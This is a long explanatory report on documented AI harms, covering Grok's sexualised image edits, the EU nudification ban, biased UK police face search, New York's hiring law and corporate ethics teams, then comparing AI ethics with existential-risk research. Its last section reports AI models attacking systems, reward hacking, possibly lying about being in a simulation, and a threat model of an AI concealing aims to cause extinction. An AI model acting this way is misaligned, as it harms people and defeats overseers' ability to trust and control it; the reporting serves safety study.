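After Elon Musk renamed Twitter X, his AI company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence) built its chatbot Grok into the site. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph, tag Grok's account and ask it to change the picture. Grok then posted the result publicly under the original post. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Musk joined in on 31 December with a picture of himself in a bikini.

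The European non-profit AI Forensics made the first large count. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted from 25 December to 1 January, without searching for particular content. A Google model labelled whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar figures. Bouchaud also looked through the images of people who seemed to be 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some very young.

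By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). If the total number of images had stayed the same, there would have been over 80% fewer such images. The actual drop was probably larger, because X had restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January and the total had also fallen.

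AI Forensics gives no sample size for the later figure, which covers only two days, and the craze may have been fading by itself. "Minimal attire" is also only a rough sign of abuse, since some people ask for pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist. Even so, a fall this steep in two weeks is hard to explain by fading interest alone. Public humiliation was a large part of the harm, so fewer such pictures on X very likely meant fewer women harmed there.

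The fall also came before, or just as, X announced its main safeguards. According to Euronews (2026), X said on 14 January that it had "implemented technological measures" against editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The drop is therefore better evidence of the effect of the earlier limit to paying users, and of any changes X made without announcing them, than of the measures it announced.

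### What X's restrictions missed

The restrictions applied only to Grok's public account on X. Its separate website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, which AI Forensics and *Wired* had reported on 7 January. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people looked like minors, and the group passed those cases to French regulators.

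Later tests found the same weakness. Nine reporters tried Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and got sexualised pictures even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women in June, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of the abuse may have moved from X to places where researchers could not count it.

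### How many images were there?

The most widely quoted figure, 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and used AI to help label them. A table from the group, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, puts 12,995 of them in the sexualised category. CCDH applied that share to an estimated total of about 4.6 million images:

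12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (*The New York Times*, 2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson used a larger sample and asked a narrower question. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to classify the pictures as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January were sexualised images of women.

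The two estimates are compatible because CCDH covered eleven days instead of nine, included men and children, and counted any picture of someone in swimwear or underwear. Neither figure is a count of victims or of images made without consent. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the people pictured had consented.

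CCDH's estimate for children is much less certain. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age add further uncertainty. People stated the figure more firmly as they repeated it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although CCDH's figure was a central estimate and its category may be wider than the legal one. Even the 30 images that Bouchaud found by hand are a serious problem.

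### Who made X act?

The order of events gives researchers a real but limited share of the credit:

| January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | After complaints from French lawmakers, Paris prosecutors begin investigating the images. India gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful content |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its first count |
| 7 | *Wired* and AI Forensics report more explicit images on Grok's own site |
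| 8–9 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok. X limits image-making to paying users |
| 12 | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14–15 | California opens an investigation. X announces further restrictions |
| 22 | CCDH and *The New York Times* publish their estimates |

Women whose pictures Grok had altered objected publicly from the start, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. Governments in France and India acted before any researcher published a count. The estimates in the millions came a week after X's main changes, so they cannot have caused those changes.

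AI Forensics' first count came in time to matter. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, used its figures on 6 January, in the week when ministers and regulators in several countries were deciding what to do. It is harder for a minister to blame such images on a few bad users when they make up half of a large sample. AI Forensics also went back to check whether the images had stopped, and told regulators where they had not.

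Journalists' work was still being used months after the January headlines. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, and both lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Virginia alleges that limiting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". The company says it promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The courts have not yet tested either account.

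### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

The scandal also changed the law, partly through lucky timing. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its requirements. Lawmakers were still considering the bill when the Grok images appeared. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI tools that undress people (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026).

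The lead negotiators' first draft had no ban on nudification apps, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*, and a Greens/EFA amendment added one to Parliament's text. On 11 March the Commission acknowledged that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems that could make non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* treats that admission as the political turning point and credits France and Spain with pressing for the ban in the negotiations. Members of Parliament were also responding to victims outside the Grok affair, such as the German television presenter Collien Fernandes, whom heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* mentions.

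Researchers gave these politicians numbers and showed that X's own fix was incomplete. Victims gave them a reason to care, and the politicians did the bargaining. A ban would probably have taken much longer if the bill had not already been in progress. The same law also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so it was a partial win for people worried about AI's present harms.

Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies to general-purpose tools whose makers have not taken reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Companies can be fined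 up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the ban's wording, which may not cover many of the images that caused the scandal. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini may show neither her intimate parts nor a sexual act. AI Forensics warned about this in January, arguing that such pictures, or one that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, can humiliate someone without being sexually explicit. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may settle how broadly regulators read the rule.

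Early signs on enforcement are mixed. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the tools off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that he could still open nine of the ten most visited nudification sites from Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. He and a colleague also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

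The test took place on the ban's first morning, which is too early to judge the law fairly. It also could not prove that the sites would break the law, because it involved no one without their consent. Finding out whether the ban reduces abuse will require repeating such checks and counting what reaches the large platforms, and X has made that difficult. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that in June 2025 X refused a request for data on these tools from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. The Commission fined X €120 million at the end of that year, partly for denying researchers access to public data.

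Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already required X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in late January and had not reached a decision by 3 December.

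## Why do harms continue after they have been shown?

Harms often continue because the organisation using a system benefits from it and can usually decide for itself whether to change it. In September 2024, for example, British police chiefs learned that their face-search software wrongly matched some groups of people far more often than others. They ordered a fix, then withdrew it a month later because it gave them fewer leads.

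### How a face search goes wrong

Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and lists those that score above a threshold. If police raise the threshold, the software lists fewer people who merely look like the suspect, but it also misses more suspects whose photographs are in the database.

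The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The testers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The database also held a picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any match was false.

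| Threshold | Missed the right person, when present | Gave a false match, when the person was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The averages don't show the large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for white people comes from about one false match in the whole test, so the exact ratios between groups mean little, but the gaps are much too large to be due to chance.

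At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed more people. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Police therefore could not remove every inequality by changing the threshold, but they could choose whether to risk more missed matches, which may leave crimes unsolved, or more false matches, which can make innocent people suspects.

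A false match puts at risk someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the person in the shop. Most false matches come from the same ethnic group as the person police are looking for, so the risk also depends on whom they search for. The laboratory estimated that if searches had the same ethnic mix as arrests, Black people would make up about 25% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70, compared with about 10% of arrests among the three groups. That estimate used a test database with equal numbers from each group, so the share in real searches would be different.

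Real searches may well produce errors more often than the test did. Camera footage is often lower in quality than the volunteers' photographs, and the real database is about a hundred times as large, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### A fix that lasted a month

The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. Police chiefs heard about them that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, then ordered a higher threshold, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey cite in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council recorded that the change greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces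 complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change in October.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many real suspects the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 correct matches per 100. The much larger fall in practice could mean that most of the lost leads were wrong, or that blurry pictures get low scores even when the match is right. Police could have checked which by investigating a sample of the lost leads. Without that check, the drop in leads is a weak reason to bring back a setting they knew to be biased.

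The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches were common and unequal.

The public and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned none of this until December 2025, although the ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about how they used data. For about 20 months, most of the people who knew about the problem wanted to keep using the software. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had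 mentioned the bias.

### The case for the police

The police and the Home Office rely mainly on human checks. The software only returns possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks them again, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The Home Office also says that face searches help police identify suspects faster and identify missing or dead people when other methods won't work.

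A stricter threshold would sacrifice some of these benefits. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, were less reassured by the lack of known victims. Their association says in The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) that this lack was "more by luck than design". A count of reported wrongful arrests also leaves out people whom officers questioned or investigated but did not arrest.

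Human checks on facial recognition matches are weaker than they sound, because a lookalike can mislead an operator just as one misled the witness in Detroit. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the wrongful arrests that resulted when officers treated a list of candidates as grounds for arrest instead of as leads to investigate.

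The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to look into this, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises their findings. Police made 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% gave at least one possible match. Some officers relied on a match without enough other checks. Forces also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, and did not always record their searches.

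The missing records matter most for the government's question, because an inspector can't count someone among those affected if nobody wrote down that a face search made that person a suspect. The inspectors' criticism of officers also undermines the main argument for keeping the lower threshold, which was that people would catch the software's mistakes.

### A replacement that is still on its way

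The Home Office had already bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, when it published the test results. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests says that police can use the algorithm accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. Officials expected it to be in use during 2026. But the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated 4 November, says that forces will be able to introduce it "from next year". By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the first findings.

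Police may not have needed to wait for a new supplier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police's version dates from 2020 and that its maker, Cognitec, has updated it several times since. A newer version would have to be tested to see whether it was fair enough, but trying one seems an obvious step.

Some police forces have acted sooner. The ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police stopped using live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.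 Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied with the rules less well when searching stored photographs than when using live cameras. This may be because database searches happen out of public view and so attract less attention from protesters and journalists than a camera van in a high street.

The government now plans a law and a watchdog. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), ministers say the watchdog will have powers to monitor police forces and enforce standards. Independent bias tests would be compulsory. If the watchdog had existed in 2024, the police could still have lowered the threshold, but they would have had to defend the decision to someone outside policing.

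### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require a passing ratio and relies on publicity and existing discrimination law to deal with bad results.

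Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices. Galdón-Clavell cites the study and describes the 5% as a share of the employers the law covers, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the 391 it covered.

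The law creates this uncertainty because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its recruiters always have the final say, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell that employer from one that uses no such tool or one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

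Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, since a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. That may be why nearly all the published audits had passing ratios. Lawyers could reasonably advise a client with poor results to stop using the tool, which would be a success for the law, but they could also reasonably advise the client to reconsider whether the law covers it.

The city's enforcement has depended largely on complaints, but applicants who get no notice cannot know there is anything to complain about. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement in a December 2025 report and found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three-quarters never reached the right department. City officials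 had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

The auditors counted possible violations, so some of the 17 may have good explanations. Even so, the gap suggests that the city could have found many more cases with the evidence it already had. A wider definition and routine inspections would probably help more than higher fines, because employers that nobody suspects don't get fined.

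### Ethics teams inside companies

Most ethics staff inside companies can only give advice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who did this work in technology companies. They usually had to persuade product teams to listen to them. Those teams worked towards launch dates and numerical targets, and avoided harm is hard to put into a target. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the ethics staff depended on. Staff who raised objections took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

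Several large companies have cut or split up their AI ethics teams since 2022. Twitter made its cuts in November 2022 as part of mass layoffs, which Elon Musk justified by saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people in 2020. It moved most of them to other teams in October 2022 and dismissed the last seven in early 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company. In a recording from the October reorganisation, obtained by Platformer, an executive told the team that senior managers were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

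Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI. It kept a separate office that sets its rules, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on the subject, just over a third of them full time. But it no longer had the ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the rules to particular products, and rules are easier to ignore without that help.

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and said that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most of the staff to generative AI, and said this would bring them closer to product development. Google split up its own responsible innovation group in early 2024 and said the change would strengthen the work. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and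 the public, and called this a routine reorganisation. Teams concerned with superintelligence can be closed too. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

There are good reasons to move ethics staff into product teams. Staff who work there hear about a design earlier, when it is easier to change, and engineers may take a colleague more seriously than an inspector. But they then report to a manager who has a launch date to meet. A company could address this by keeping some specialists in product teams and giving a separate group the power to delay a release. Few companies have given an ethics team that power, and those that do can later withdraw it.

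### Later deadlines and weaker enforcement

Laws can give companies a reason to act that doesn't depend on their managers' goodwill, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have recently postponed or weakened several of them. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

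Supporters of the delay argued that a small company would have had to pay for compliance work without knowing whether it was the right work. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and some governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. But the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly, so the delay leaves more systems exempt even after the duties begin. Data protection and equality laws still apply in the meantime, although they did not reveal what was happening inside Barcelona's hiring process.

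The US federal government has cut back its enforcement of disparate impact law, under which a policy can be illegal if it disadvantages one group without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended that. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then told its staff to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

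This matters more for discrimination by software than for most other kinds. An auditor can show that a program rejects more women than men, but a program has no motives, and its makers seldom write down that they wanted that result. Most of the evidence ethics researchers produce is therefore of disparate impact.

In his order, Trump argues that the doctrine comes close to presuming discrimination wherever groups have different results, and that it pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. The second point has some merit, since some employers do treat the four-fifths benchmark as a target. The first is weaker, because employers can still defend a test as necessary for the job.

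The order could not repeal the doctrine in employment law, because Congress wrote it into a statute in 1991, so workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over join together in a case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. But a private lawsuit takes years and needs a plaintiff who suspects the software, whereas the commission can start an investigation on its own.

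In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required makers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. Businesses called the duties vague and expensive, and the governor, Jared Polis, signed the bill with open reservations. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May, before it took effect, with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The new version drops the general duty of care and concentrates on telling people when software has influenced an important decision about them, explaining bad outcomes and offering a human review.

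Supporters of the new law can argue that a right to an explanation is easier for people to use than a broad duty is to enforce. The right should help someone whose file contains a mistake, but it is much less useful against a bias that shows up only across thousands of applicants, because each applicant will get an explanation that seems reasonable.

### Repair or abolition

Some researchers and campaigners conclude from cases like these that certain systems should be abandoned rather than repaired. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, takes this view of police face recognition. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate. A perfectly accurate system would never confuse two Black women, but it would help police identify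 everyone at a protest. On this view, a project like Gender Shades risks helping companies build a better surveillance tool.

Others would accept the technology on certain conditions. Liberty, a British civil rights group, asked the government to stop expanding it until strong safeguards were in place. In June 2026 several digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the minimum legal protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

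People who prefer repairing facial recognition to abolishing it argue that, without it, police would lose a way to identify rapists and missing people and would go back to witnesses, who also make mistakes about faces. The Home Office cites fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests in six months while crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before. The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar places that had no cameras.

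Which side is right depends partly on the harm. If the main problem is false matches, a better algorithm and a stricter threshold would remove much of it. Neither would remove the custody photographs that police should have deleted, and an accurate search might even make those photographs a greater threat to the people in them.

Abolitionists also say that audits make bad systems look respectable. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that the effort to "solve" bias distracts people from asking whether a system should exist at all. The Home Office has given them a good example. In its summary of the Idemia tests, it said only that some settings showed no significant difference between groups. By November 2026 it was describing the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", in an announcement that also included funding to triple the number of vans with live cameras.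 The Home Office was using a software test to help justify more surveillance, although the test couldn't show how officers would use the results.

Auditors reply that police are using the technology anyway, so outsiders need some way to judge it. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, makes this argument. Its checklist covers law and ethics as well as accuracy. The centre applied it to three British police deployments, found that all three failed, and called for a ban on police face recognition in public places.

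An audit can therefore support abolition if the auditors are free to ask whether police should use the system at all. The National Physical Laboratory had a narrower job. It measured the software well, but the Home Office commissioned the work and decided when to publish it, and the police decided how to respond. Under the government's plans, the new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

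## How does existential-risk research differ in evidence and method?

AI ethics researchers can check their conclusions against records of what a system did to people, while existential-risk researchers use current models, theory and forecasts to reason about a disaster that hasn't happened and that, if it were extinction, would leave nobody to check their conclusions. This difference narrowed in September 2026, when Anthropic published an investigation of real damage its own models had caused.

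| | AI ethics research | Existential-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | Deployed systems and the organisations that use them | The most capable models, often before release, and scenarios about later ones |
| What counts as evidence | Records, measurements, complaints, court findings | Experiments on models, theory, forecasts |
| Whom they ask | People the system affects, and those who use it on them | Technical experts, forecasters, company staff |
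| What remedy they seek | Repairing, restricting or withdrawing a system, and laws that make this happen | Safer training, containment and monitoring, and sometimes slower development |
| How they would know it worked | A smaller measured gap, or fewer people harmed | No catastrophe, and better test results in the meantime |

Existential-risk researchers usually ask experts, because the victims of a future disaster can't report it. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, questioned 24 US-based specialists in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The specialists doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they grew more sceptical over the three rounds of questions. Such a panel knows the technology and the politics, but it leaves out everyone else who would share the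 risk. The teachers in Hawai'i who examined chatbots could tell what the answers had left out, even though they had much less technical knowledge than the panel.

The two fields also propose different remedies. Some engineers complain that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion give them nothing specific to build, a complaint Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. The complaint is fair for some recommendations, but not for the work on health software, where the researchers told the manufacturer exactly which prediction to change.

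The success of existential-risk research is also harder to measure. Raji and Buolamwini could run the Gender Shades test again and compare the error rates. Researchers cannot directly measure how much a safety team has reduced the risk of extinction, so they look at indirect signs, such as whether a new model behaves more safely in tests than the last one.

### Threat models

A threat model describes step by step how a disaster could happen, so that researchers can look for steps that would fail. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes one in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, all sceptical of the danger, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

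They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Engineered pathogens might kill an even larger share, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, although much more powerful greenhouse gases might.

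In every scenario, the AI had to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer's team judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about but could not rule it out.

That result is more useful than a bare probability because it identifies things people can act on. Fewer nuclear weapons and better surveillance for new diseases would help even if AI never threatened anyone. But the team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether one would try. It also considered only human extinction, so it did not assess a permanent loss of human control. And because it covered only three known dangers, it could miss methods that an AI could invent but people couldn't.

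### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Researchers can test some steps in a threat model directly. One common fear is that chatbots will help untrained people make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, which multiple-choice questions can't measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the experiments. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones.

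Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI models, said the result surprised many experts.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Only nine people finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

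The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more, and a trained biologist may gain more from AI than a novice. Tests on a computer also gave different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large benefits for novices on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks, although only ten people did the written and multiple-choice ones. As with tests of bias, results on the more artificial task did not reliably predict results on the realistic one.

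A capability test can also be too easy. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone, so it had to rely partly on past trends and on what Anthropic told it.

### Experiments on the models themselves

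To study what causes dangerous behaviour, researchers sometimes train a model to have a flaw, much as medical researchers breed mice with a disease. They often use small models, which are cheaper to train. In 2026, however, Anthropic trained a version of a large model, Claude Opus 4.8, to have a strong tendency towards reward hacking, which means exploiting mistakes in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

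Anthropic then put this model into a simplified simulation of the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The model could complete its task only by attacking an imitation of the site, which it did in 38% of runs. Eight ordinary Claude models, including the unaltered Opus 4.8, never attacked it.

The unaltered model gives this experiment a control. The two versions differed in their extra training, so that training very probably caused the attacks. The Barcelona audit could not isolate a cause like this. But the flaw was put in the model deliberately, so the experiment shows what such a flaw can do and doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one. The zeros are not very reassuring either, because one of the eight models, Mythos 5, had attacked real computers in a different test.

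Interpretability researchers look at the numbers a model computes internally while it works, and try to match patterns in them to ideas such as "this is a lie". Anthropic used these methods on Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written during its real attack that it was in a simulation. The analysis "weakly" suggested, in Anthropic's word, that some of those statements were inconsistent with the model's internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Caution is reasonable, because the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of lie but much worse on new ones.

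### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It gives evidence for each step, so a reader can challenge the weakest one. It combines the other methods. For example, a company might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it is unlikely to misuse the abilities it has, and that safeguards would catch any attempt.

Anthropic's risk reports work in much the same way. In the first, the company argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, outside reviewers accepted in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But they disagreed with the company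 about its early-warning threshold, which they thought those models might already have crossed.

Most readers can't judge who was right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason, since safety researchers worry about faster development. But the removal means the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways.

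Reviewers have sometimes had even less freedom. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, the veto gave Anthropic the same kind of power over its reviewers that HireVue had when it set the scope of its own audit.

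### Arguing towards something that has not happened

Auditors use records of past cases to draw conclusions about the people a system affects now. Galdón-Clavell, for example, used past records to judge how Barcelona's agency treated its candidates. Her conclusions could be wrong if records are missing or the system has changed, but better records would settle many of these doubts.

An argument about extinction needs more steps. If a present model does something harmful in a test, researchers still have to argue that a more capable model might do the same outside a test, that people might fail to stop it, and that the damage might be permanent. Experiments mostly provide evidence about present models, so researchers have to support the later steps with theory and judgement. For example, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict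 Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the novice trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans would be twice as high. A trial can measure the increase in success, but forecasters have to use their judgement to estimate the likelihood of an outbreak.

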